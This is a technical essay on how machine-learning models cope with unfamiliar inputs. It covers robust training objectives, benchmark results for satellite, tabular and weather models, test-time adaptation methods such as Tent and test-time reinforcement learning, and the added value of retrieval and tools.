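All these experiments use problems that people had already solved. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum speedups. Its research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Scott Aaronson reported the same month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof had been certified in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In December, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) describes a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician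 Carlo Pagano.

Nobody had written these proofs before, so no training set contained them. They show that models can produce more than what they have seen. This is consistent with the guessing bound on missing facts, because a theorem, unlike a locker code, follows from axioms and earlier results.

But the proofs don't show that parameters alone were enough, because one came from a search lasting days and the other from many agents with a mathematician's guidance. A proof checker would make a particularly large difference. If a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, a checker lets the system keep trying until a proof passes, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. Otherwise the valid proof is lost among thousands of wrong ones, and taking the most common answer won't find it.

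The proofs also do not settle the dispute about reinforcement learning. To measure its contribution, someone would have to run the model from before that training in the same system, with the same number of attempts, and check whether it also found the proofs.

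## Training for robustness before deployment

Developers can also try to prepare a model for unfamiliar inputs without knowing exactly which ones it will receive. Yang and colleagues list data augmentation, adversarial training, label smoothing, invariant learning and model ensembles among the ways to do this. These methods work only if future inputs resemble the training data in some respect, and they differ mainly in the kind of resemblance they require.

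### What each method assumes

Suppose the training data come in groups, such as photographs from different countries. Let L_g(θ) be the expected loss on group g of a model with parameters θ, and let π_g be the group's share of the data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss,

Σ π_g · L_g(θ).

This is suitable when the groups occur in about the same proportions after deployment as in training. A group with 1% of the data gets only 1% of the weight, so a model can do badly on it with little effect on its average loss.

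Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst group instead,

max_g L_g(θ).

This removes the assumption about proportions. Whatever shares q_g the groups have in deployment, the expected loss is Σ q_g · L_g(θ), a weighted average that can't exceed the largest group loss. A model with an error of at most 10% on every training group therefore has an error of at most 10% on any mixture of them. The method still assumes that future inputs are a mixture of the training groups. It also loses its effect if a large network fits every training example, because the training loss is then close to zero for every group.

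Invariant risk minimisation aims to go beyond mixtures by using only relationships that are the same in every group. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a final predictor w. It then minimises

Σ L_g(w ∘ Φ), on condition that w minimises L_g(w′ ∘ Φ) over all w′ for every group g.

The condition requires one final predictor to be the best choice for each group separately. This approach assumes that a relationship shared by all the training groups will also hold in future.

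Data augmentation trains the model on altered copies of its inputs. It minimises the average loss L(f_θ(t(x)), y) over random transformations t, such as crops, blurs and changes of colour. For this to work, the developer has to know that t leaves the correct answer unchanged. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but mirroring a road sign that points left makes it point right. Future changes also have to resemble t. Adversarial training uses the most damaging change to each input within a small size limit set by the developer, so it prepares the model only for changes within that limit.

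Wider pretraining data can leave the objective as it is. The aim is to make fewer inputs unfamiliar in the first place.

### Three training groups and a fourth

For example, a classifier might have to tell dogs from cats, which are equally common, using two cues. The animal's shape is right 85% of the time in every group. The background (grass suggests a dog, a sofa suggests a cat) is right 95%, 90% and 86% of the time in the three training groups. The cues' errors are independent. The table gives the error rate of a rule that uses only one cue.

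| Rule | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Any mixture of the three | Fourth group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 5% | 10% | 14% | 5–14% | 90% |
| Follow the shape | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

When the cues disagree, the background is more likely to be right in all three training groups. Minimising either the average error or the worst group's error therefore leads to the background rule. The worst-case guarantee is correct, since no mixture of the three groups raises the error above 14%.

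In the fourth group, people usually photograph their dogs on sofas and their cats in gardens, so the background predicts the animal correctly only 10% of the time. In any mixture of the training groups, it would predict correctly between 86% and 95% of the time. The fourth group is therefore outside every such mixture, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Invariant risk minimisation would reject the background cue because the probability that an image with grass shows a dog is 95% in one group and 86% in another, so no single predictor based on the background gives the best probabilities for both. It would accept the shape cue, for which one predictor is best in both groups. The resulting model errs 15% of the time in the fourth group but triples the error in the first.

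The invariance assumption can also fail. If the fourth group consisted of night-time photographs in which the shape indicated the correct label only 60% of the time, the shape rule would misclassify the other 40%. And if the background had indicated the correct label 90% of the time in all three training groups, the method would have kept it as a predictor.

The shape rule is one parameter setting that handles the sofa photographs. But a developer can't tell from the three groups alone which cue will keep working, so they must either assume an answer or collect some photographs of dogs on sofas.

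### Objectives against data

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs and sketches. Earlier comparisons of methods for generalising to new domains had used inconsistent datasets, networks and tuning. Under equal conditions, none of the specialised methods they tested beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

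A year later, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. It was much more accurate on unusual versions of a standard image benchmark than earlier classifiers that matched it on the original. Fang and colleagues (2022) tested several possible causes of this robustness, including the size of the training set, the use of captions and the loss function, and traced most of it to the diversity of the training images.

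Satellite images are a good test of how much pretraining improves robustness, because developers have pretrained many models specifically on them. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) compared eight such models on 11 tasks, using paired datasets that differ in time, place, scale or sensor. The models did around 20% worse on the shifted data, whatever their architecture, size, pretraining or fine-tuning. General vision models and models trained only on the task itself were about as robust. No model was best throughout. With full fine-tuning, the top three each came first on one or two of the five types of shift.

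In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out that EarthShift measures only accuracy. They also measured whether models built on 16 frozen image encoders were appropriately confident. For each encoder, they trained a small classifier on clean images and tested it on artificially damaged ones. The table gives the average accuracy on four classification datasets.

| Damage | None | Severity 3 of 5 | Severity 5 of 5 |
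|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |

Some of this loss is not a failure to generalise. At the highest severity, the simulated cloud covers the whole image, and no model could recover the answer where the cloud is opaque. The researchers also did not train any models on damaged images, so the results provide little evidence about how much augmentation would have helped.

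Pretraining on satellite or aerial images gave no more stability than pretraining on ordinary photographs, and it made the confidence problem worse. In one comparison, about 14% of cases for the satellite encoders were confident wrong answers on images whose internal representation had changed a lot, compared with 6% for the general encoders. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize, from correlational evidence, that satellite pretraining produces representations that barely react to damage, so the classifier's confidence stays high while the useful information disappears.

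On the *GeoCrossBench* benchmark, the best existing remote-sensing models did not outperform DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and every model's performance fell by 5–25% when the test images had extra colour bands. *MMEarth-Bench* (2026) reports that pretraining tends to help when labelled data are scarce, but that models still generalise poorly to new places.

These results are compatible with the explanation of CLIP's robustness. A large collection of satellite images may still lack diversity, and it may not include images like those from a new sensor. Robustness depends on whether the additional data contain the kind of variation that the model will meet, so the number of images is a poor guide.

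### Tables of data under three kinds of shift

The measured losses are much smaller for tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled examples as part of their input and predict the missing labels in new rows without changing their parameters. *Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on three datasets. In the task of predicting whether Americans vote, the labelled examples came from outside the South and the shifted test data came from the South. The two sets differed in household poverty when the task was predicting high lead levels in children's blood, and in how common each outcome was when the task was predicting whether people repay home loans.

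AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, depending on the type of shift. Shifts in poverty caused the largest losses and shifts in geography the smallest. TabFM and LimiX needed too much computation to run on the voting data. Loza and colleagues conclude that every model gets worse under every shift, but their summary includes some negative gaps, so a few scores rose slightly.

The loan result is hard to interpret. Pure label shift changes only how common each outcome is, which doesn't affect AUC because AUC always compares one person who repays with one who doesn't. The shift does make the predicted probabilities less accurate, but the study did not report their accuracy. The in-distribution test also had only 278 rows. Even with equal numbers of both outcomes, an AUC of about 0.72 would be uncertain by roughly 0.06 in either direction, as much as the largest gap in the study.

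The comparison of training data is also weak. Models pretrained on real tables had higher scores but no smaller gaps than those pretrained on synthetic tables, but the researchers count TabFM in the real-table group even though they describe its training data as synthetic. It is safer to conclude that models that scored better on ordinary data also tended to score better on shifted data, as in earlier work on conventional methods.

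### Useful features in the middle of the network

Some of the performance lost under distribution shift comes from how a model uses its features. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal vectors at each layer of a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, using 11 image datasets. Classifiers on the last layer did best on data like those in pretraining, but classifiers on middle layers did better on unfamiliar data, and their advantage grew with the apparent size of the shift.

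The best place within a layer to take the classifier's input from changed too. The feed-forward step in each layer expands a vector to four times its length and then compresses it again. On images with speckle noise, a classifier that used the expanded vector at its best layer was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the usual choice, the layer's final output. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the final output did better, with 92.1% compared with 85.3% for the expanded vector.

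The later layers had apparently specialised in the pretraining task and made other information harder to extract. A developer can recover some accuracy by using the output from a different part of the same network, without changing its parameters. But this requires labelled examples from the new data to train a classifier, as the researchers did. They also judged the size of a shift partly by how well the model performed after fine-tuning, which depends on how hard the dataset is as well as how unfamiliar it is.

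### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather models are useful for testing extrapolation because researchers know which past weather the models were trained on. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. They forecast several days by repeatedly predicting the atmosphere a few hours ahead.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on five versions of the data, with five random starts for each. They removed samples with tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 or above from one version. They tested the models on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category.

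A cyclone's central pressure falls as it strengthens. The lowest tropical pressure left in the reduced data was 988 hectopascals, while a Category 5 storm falls below 970. The predictions of the model trained on the reduced data barely went below 980. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in training, the model predicted that it would weaken. A model trained after removing the same amount of data at random did fairly well, so the size of the training set was not the cause. Scores for global weather and storm tracks were normal, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed this failure.

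Removing the strong cyclones from only one ocean did much less harm. A model trained without the Western Pacific's strong cyclones still forecast 3 of the 13 test storms there about as well as the model trained on all the data. All the training sets included equally low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, but these did not help, probably because a different physical process drives them.

The same group found a natural example in Dubai, where a storm in April 2024 brought an area average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the highest value for Dubai in its training data was 33 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data, some with more rain. When they fine-tuned GraphCast on data in which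 such storms outside Dubai never exceeded 30 mm, its forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

This is good evidence that what the model learns in one region affects its forecasts in another. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because the altered data trained it to predict no more than 30 mm for storms of this type. The cyclone experiment is more convincing on that point, since it removed the strong storms instead of giving them false values.

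In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. Most of the AI models had smaller errors than the leading physics-based forecast on ordinary days, but larger errors on the records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if the forecasts for each location had a soft upper limit. The physics-based model solves equations that still hold at unprecedented temperatures.

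Some of the underestimation has other causes. Models trained to minimise squared error tend to smooth out small, intense features, and GraphCast underestimated the heaviest rain even when its training data contained heavier rainfall. The reconstruction also understates the winds of strong cyclones, so a model that accurately reproduces it will do the same.

Newer AI models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one average, have improved on part of this. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the best of these models, FGN, forecast position better than the leading physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but still underestimated the strongest winds. A storm's path depends largely on common large-scale winds, so better position forecasts are weak evidence that the model can extrapolate.

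In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), Alet, Andersson and colleagues largely fixed the wind problem by changing the data. Their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, learns from about 20 terabytes of global weather data and about 10 megabytes of records on nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. It forecast maximum wind speed more accurately than a specialised high-resolution hurricane model. Its forecasts of a cyclone's position five days ahead were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the physics-based ensemble. These results show how well the right data can correct a known weakness. They don't show whether the model can forecast storms stronger than those in its records, because the test storms were new but not chosen to be stronger.

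### How quickly more data helps

The answer depends on whether the inputs in question are scarce in the training data or missing from them. For scarce ones, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a guarantee. They consider transformers that receive examples of a new numerical prediction task in the input, as tabular foundation models do. If π is the distribution of tasks in pretraining and μ the distribution in use, the avoidable squared error is at most

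4R · √((χ²(μ, π) + 1) · E) + 2B.

Here R bounds the size of the expected outputs. E is how far the model falls short of the ideal predictor for the pretraining tasks, and B is that predictor's avoidable error on the tasks in use. χ²(μ, π) measures the shift. For a finite list of task types, χ² + 1 equals Σ μᵢ²/πᵢ.

If a type makes up 1% of the pretraining data and all of the inputs in use, this sum is 1/0.01 = 100, and the first term is ten times as large as it would be without a shift. Making E 100 times smaller would cancel the difference, and pretraining a larger model on more data can make E arbitrarily small. For a type that makes up one millionth of the pretraining data, E would have to be a million times smaller. For a type that never occurs in pretraining, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

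A larger corpus also includes types of input that a smaller one misses. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/iᵃ, with a greater than 1. After n random examples, the share of new inputs that belong to unseen types shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−(1−1/a).

| Exponent a | Data needed to halve the unseen share | Reduction from 1,000 times more data |
|---|---|---|
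| 2 | 4 times as much | 32-fold |
| 1.5 | 8 times as much | 10-fold |
| 1.2 | 64 times as much | 3-fold |

This calculation is idealised, and a model may need many examples of a type before it handles that type well. But the calculation shows why simply enlarging a corpus can bring slow progress when the tail is long. Choosing data to fill a known gap can be far more efficient. The cyclone records that improved WeatherNext Cyclones are about one two-millionth the size of its other training data.

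Pooling data from different regions makes the training set more likely to include rare events. Sun and colleagues estimate that rain like Dubai's falls there about once in 150 years, so a 42-year record has a 25% chance of including such a day. With ten similar regions whose weather is independent, the chance that at least one record includes it rises to 94%. Pooling helps only if the model can transfer what it learns between regions, as GraphCast seems to.

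Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, propose generating storms stronger than any in the historical archive, which grows by only one year of data each year. They start from a real hurricane, Fiona, and use gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes to the initial conditions that produce a more severe storm. The resulting storm follows a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, but its central pressure is more than 20 hectopascals lower. They suggest that such storms could serve as synthetic training data, among other uses. The storms can add to a training set only what the weather model that generated them gets right. If that model was trained on the same archive as the model being trained, it may have the same soft limit.

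## Updating the model at test time

Test-time adaptation uses the inputs a model receives at test time to change its parameters, internal statistics or prompt, whereas robust training has to prepare the model before anyone has seen those inputs. Wang and colleagues consider such adaptation methods "effective for mild shifts" but unable to supply missing knowledge, run symbolic computation or resolve an ambiguous task. Whether that assessment is fair depends on what the method learns from, since a batch of unlabelled photographs provides much less information about the correct answers than a few worked examples or an automatic score.

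### Making predictions more confident

The best-known method for unlabelled inputs comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It applies to image classifiers that normalise their internal features, which means replacing each feature x with

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are parameters that training has set. Tent first replaces the training data's μ and σ with those of the current batch of test images. It then adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters, to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions,

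H = −Σ p_c · log p_c,

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability. In each update, the model classifies a batch, Tent computes the average entropy and takes one gradient step on γ and β, and the next batch goes through the adjusted model. The justification is that confident predictions are right more often than hesitant ones.

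On the most heavily damaged images in CIFAR-10-C, a standard test of robustness to noise, blur and similar damage, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation. Replacing μ and σ cut it to 17.3%, and minimising entropy as well cut it to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from replacing the statistics. If fog raises a feature by the same amount in every image, the batch mean rises by that amount too, and subtracting the mean cancels the change. This needs no labels, because fog doesn't change the class of the object in the image. But the same correction does harm if the mean has moved because the batch contains more dogs than usual.

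The entropy step has no such link to the cause of the shift. A gradient step of size η, taken directly on the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, changes the score of class c by

η · p_c · (log p_c + H).

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat a 60% probability of showing a dog and a 40% probability of showing a cat. The entropy is 0.673, using natural logarithms. With η = 1, one step raises the score for "dog" by 0.097 and lowers the score for "cat" by the same amount, so the probability of "dog" rises to 64.6%. After five steps it is 89%. The model has become much more confident in the wrong answer, and a photograph of a dog with the same predicted probabilities would have produced the same update. Tent changes the scores only through γ and β, which all images share, so other images in the batch can push the scores in the opposite direction, but this helps only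 if the model is right about most of them.

Tent can do harm when the model is wrong about most of the test images. A model trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. Tent also didn't help on CIFAR 10.1 and ImageNetV2, test sets that researchers made by repeating the original data collection, although models do worse on both than on the originals. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), work on a later method found that adapting on images with high-entropy predictions can hurt performance.

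### Auxiliary tasks and prompts

Test-time training gives the model a second task that needs no human labels. In a 2019 version, the network first learns to classify images and to recognise how far an image has been rotated, using some of the same layers for both tasks. When a test image arrives, the method rotates it, trains the shared layers on the rotation task, and then classifies the image. *Tent* reports an error rate of 17.5% for this method on the same damaged CIFAR-10 images, compared with 14.3% for its own. Unlike Tent, test-time training can work with a single image. Later versions reconstruct the input instead of predicting its rotation, which helps most on unusual inputs, according to *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024).

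The second task has to make sense for the new data. An aerial photograph has no natural way up, for example, so recognising its rotation would teach a model very little.

Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the text prompt and leaves the image model unchanged. It suits models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with a description of each class. The method makes 64 randomly cropped and flipped copies of a test image, keeps the copies with the most confident predictions, and averages those predictions. It then takes one gradient step on the prompt to reduce the entropy of the average.

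Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, measured what each stage contributes on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. Selecting copies added 18.94 percentage points of accuracy, and averaging them added 2.13. The gradient step changed accuracy by −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. They also proved that for any two classes, the step favours whichever one the average already ranks higher, as in the cat example.

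Selecting copies by entropy also fails on the errors that a better selection could have fixed. These are the 49–73% of errors in which at least one copy had produced the right class. On these images, entropy ranked correct copies above incorrect ones no better than chance (an AUC of 0.503). Choosing copies by entropy gave 20% accuracy, compared with 17% for choosing at random and 84% for choosing with the labels.

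Sukumar and Thayasiyam had more success with the size of each crop, which the software already has but the model's predictions do not contain. Combining crop size with entropy improved accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets. However, they used labelled images to choose two settings for the combined rule and did not tune the entropy rule.

An earlier comparison, *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 adaptation methods on 15 datasets, using CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. It also found that newer methods gained little over the pioneering ones. The newer methods combined poorly with earlier fine-tuning and often made the models less trustworthy as they made them more accurate.

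### Identical inputs, opposite labels

Some shifts are beyond any method that sees only inputs. Suppose a factory's camera photographs bolts, some shiny and some matte. One customer accepts only shiny bolts and another accepts only matte ones, so the photographs are the same for both customers but every correct label is reversed. After adapting to the photographs, a model accepts a particular bolt with probability a. Its error probability is 1 − a if the customer wants that kind of bolt and a if the customer does not. The average over the two customers is

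½ · (1 − a) + ½ · a = ½.

This holds for every bolt, and therefore for the whole batch. If the model sometimes gives neither answer and we count that as an error, the average is higher. As with support mismatch, no algorithm can do better, because the data are the same in both cases and would still be the same with more photographs.

The argument is a case of the guessing bound in which the data include unlabelled inputs. It matters in practice because, as Tamang and colleagues point out, concept shift can occur while the inputs stay the same. Foggy photographs are an exception only because we assume that fog does not change what a photograph shows.

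### Collapse over long deployments

A model that gives every image the same label with complete confidence has an entropy of zero. Tent computes its updates from whole batches to discourage this collapse, but it can still happen in a long deployment. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation on a long stream of images in which the type of damage kept changing. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Restoring the original parameters at regular intervals did at least as well as the best of these methods on every benchmark.

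Each reset also discards what the model has usefully learned. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) therefore reset the model only when its average prediction becomes unusually concentrated on a few classes, and they start with the layers nearest the output, where the damage begins. They report a 44% improvement over the previous best method on the hardest version of the same benchmark. The criterion is sensible but can trigger unnecessary resets, because a stream that really contains mostly one class would produce much the same pattern of predictions.

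### Learning from a puzzle's own examples

A single labelled bolt would show which customer the factory is supplying. Puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) also include labelled examples. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. If 1,000 rules seem equally likely at first and each pair rules out nine in ten of those that remain, three pairs are enough to identify the rule.

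Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a language model on these pairs before asking it to solve the puzzle. A few pairs make a very small training set, so the system first generates altered versions, for example by rotating the grids. Training on the pairs adds no information that the model couldn't read in its prompt, but it can help the model use that information.

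This soon became a dominant approach to ARC among systems based on language models, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). The technique also relied on extensive earlier training, including on 400,000 additional puzzles in the same style. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, report 58% on ARC's private test set, the best score at the time. Solving several altered versions of a puzzle and voting on the answer raised their accuracy by up to 260%, and training at test time raised it by a further 300%. Relative gains this large are easier to achieve from a low starting score. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) compares how the amount of training before and during the test affects two newer systems.

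### Learning from a vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies ordinary reward training to questions without an answer key. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 64 answers to each question in a benchmark. The most common answer becomes the label, and matching answers receive a reward of 1. The table shows single-attempt accuracy before and after training, in percent. AMC is another mathematics test, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

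| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These are large gains for a method that receives no outside information about the answers. They are possible because the models could already solve many of the questions some of the time. Training can also make a model more accurate than the original model's votes. On AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of the original model's 16-answer votes. The votes improve as the model does, and training on one question can help with another.

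Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to finish an answer. Before training, the same small model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions, compared with 36.3% of the medium ones, and it used an average of 2,339 of the 3,072 tokens allowed. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest questions in 624 tokens. The gain was much smaller on the hardest questions, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

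Zuo and colleagues explain why the method can still work when the vote picks a wrong label. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote gave the right label for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When wrong answers are scattered, most of them don't match the wrong label, so they correctly receive no reward.

Training can reinforce wrong answers even when 92% of the rewards are correct. Suppose that 10 of 64 answers agree on the same wrong number, 2 are right, and the other 52 are scattered across other wrong numbers. Those 52 correctly receive a reward of zero, so 81% of the rewards are correct. But training reinforces only the 10 wrong answers that agree, and it makes the 2 right answers less likely.

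Taking more votes can make a wrong majority more likely. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability ½ + γ, where γ is positive, the chance that the majority of m independent votes is wrong is at most e^(−2mγ²). If it is right with probability ½ − γ, that chance is at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). A model that is right 60% of the time has a wrong majority about 5% of the time with 65 votes and less than 0.1% of the time with 257. For a model that is right 40% of the time, those figures are about 95% and more than 99.9%. Without outside information, there is generally no way to tell which case applies, because votes can agree on a wrong answer as strongly as on a correct one.

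Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window*, tracked individual questions through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of the questions were solvable from the start and stayed so, accuracy fell on 21.6%, and only 0.7% became solvable. Once a wrong answer dominated the vote, the right one rarely recovered.

The damage was concentrated in weaker models. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of questions for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and on 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's overall score still rose, from 43.9% to 52.1%. If both figures describe the same point in training, the model must still have solved some of the questions on which its accuracy fell, at least part of the time.

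More complex voting methods have improved only slightly on majority voting. *CoRE* (2026) reports that, across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, majority voting raised accuracy by 20.4 points, and a method that also weighs confidence and agreement between answers raised it by 21.7. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses tools to check the answers before the vote, which adds evidence from outside the model.

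### Learning from a score

For some problems, a program can score any proposed solution even though nobody knows the best one. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on one such problem at a time. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 training steps, the model writes 512 candidate solutions, many by modifying promising earlier ones. The program scores them, and training adjusts a low-rank correction to the model's weights. A run costs about $500.

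Ordinary reward training raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore weights each solution by

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)),

where R is its score and β controls how strongly training favours the best. Suppose three solutions score 1 and a fourth scores 2. With β = 2, the weights are 0.39 for each of the three and 2.84 for the fourth, which gets 71% of the total.

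The table compares the results, published in January 2026, with earlier records and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training. The first two rows are open problems in mathematics, where the score is a bound on an unknown constant. The kernel is a program for a graphics processor. The last two rows come from a programming contest and a benchmark for cleaning up gene-activity data.

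| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 attempts, no training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Kernel running time, H100 (microseconds) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
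| Gene-activity data (higher is better) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover did not set a record on every problem. It fell short of an earlier AI result on a second autocorrelation inequality (0.959 against 0.961), only matched the best known circle packings in a square, and did not beat the best human entry in another kernel competition. On Erdős' problem, sampling without training was enough to beat the earlier record.

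On the H100 kernel, an experiment separated the contributions of training and search. The full method produced a kernel that ran in 1,203 microseconds in the researchers' own measurements. Reusing earlier solutions without training gave 2,061 microseconds, and training without reuse gave 5,274, hardly better than independent attempts. The parameter updates therefore helped a great deal, but only when combined with a store of earlier solutions outside the model. The kernel was also about twice as fast as the best human entry on the A100, a processor not used in the training score.

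The method needs a score that improves gradually. Training can learn from a slow kernel that runs slightly faster than the others, but a locker gives no partial signal because it either opens or stays shut. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the main task for future work is handling problems with rare or yes-or-no rewards. A follow-up, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), reduces the computation needed for training by updating only a small model that proposes high-level changes.

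### How mild is mild?

The size of a shift is a poor guide to whether a test-time update will help. Tent eliminated about two-thirds of the errors on the most severely damaged CIFAR-10 images, even though that shift is large. The bolts look the same for both customers, yet no method can sort them from photographs alone. Wang and colleagues' description fits unlabelled inputs if "mild" means that the correct answers can still be predicted from features the model already has.

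The claim is too strong for methods with a more informative signal. The examples in an ARC puzzle resolve the kind of task ambiguity that Wang and colleagues consider out of reach, and in TTT-Discover, a model guided by a scoring program found solutions better than any that people had found. Wang and colleagues may not have had these methods in mind, since the signals they list are unlabelled inputs, pseudo-labels and auxiliary objectives. A scoring program is also an outside resource, so TTT-Discover is not a purely parameter-based method. It also does not contradict Claim 1, which exempts anything derivable from deployment data. Their point about missing knowledge still holds unless the signal contains the missing fact. A worked example could include the locker code, but no amount of voting among the model's own guesses would reveal it.

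## What retrieval, tools and abstention add

Wang and colleagues propose giving deployed models many outside resources besides scoring programs, including search engines, calculators and people who can answer difficult questions. How much these add depends on whether the system uses them at the right time and whether the information it gets back is correct.

### A proposition that is true by design

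Let T be the external resources available to a system: a searchable collection of documents, a set of tools and a channel for passing questions to a person. Proposition 1 defines the inputs that an agentic system can reach as

R_ε^ag = R_ε(Θ_feasible) ∪ R_ε^ext(T).

The second set contains every input that some sequence of resource calls, with or without the model, handles within the tolerance. The agentic set is the union of the two sets, so it is at least as large as the set that parameters reach alone. It is strictly larger if the resources supply information or computation that no feasible parameters do. Wang and colleagues call the proposition "tautological by design" and say that its content lies in the choice of resources. For instance, a search index that gains new documents every day enlarges the reachable set daily without retraining.

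The claim of strict enlargement has the same weakness as Definition 5. That definition already puts the question about the locker code in the parameter-reachable set, so the document containing the code adds nothing to the set. Averaging over the possible codes fixes this, because a system that finds and reads the document can be right every time, while any other system has to guess.

The phrase "some sequence of calls" is also generous. If the code is in one document among ten million, some query will find it, so the question is in the set even if the system would never issue that query. The union therefore describes a system that always makes the right choice. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly from memory, and searching gives the right answer 80% of the time on any question. A system that searches only when its memory is wrong gets 60 + 0.8 · 40 = 92 right. A more realistic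 system might search for 75% of the questions it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right. It would get about 83 right, hardly more than the 80 it would get by always searching.

### Four conditions for an agentic system

Wang and colleagues reserve the word "agentic" for systems that make such choices and meet four requirements. The system must diagnose whether and how an input is OOD for the relevant training stages (perception). It must use that diagnosis to choose between at least two responses, including one that updates parameters and one that does not (strategy selection). At least one response must use something outside the model (external action). The system must also check its output and, if the check fails, return to the diagnosis or choose again (verification).

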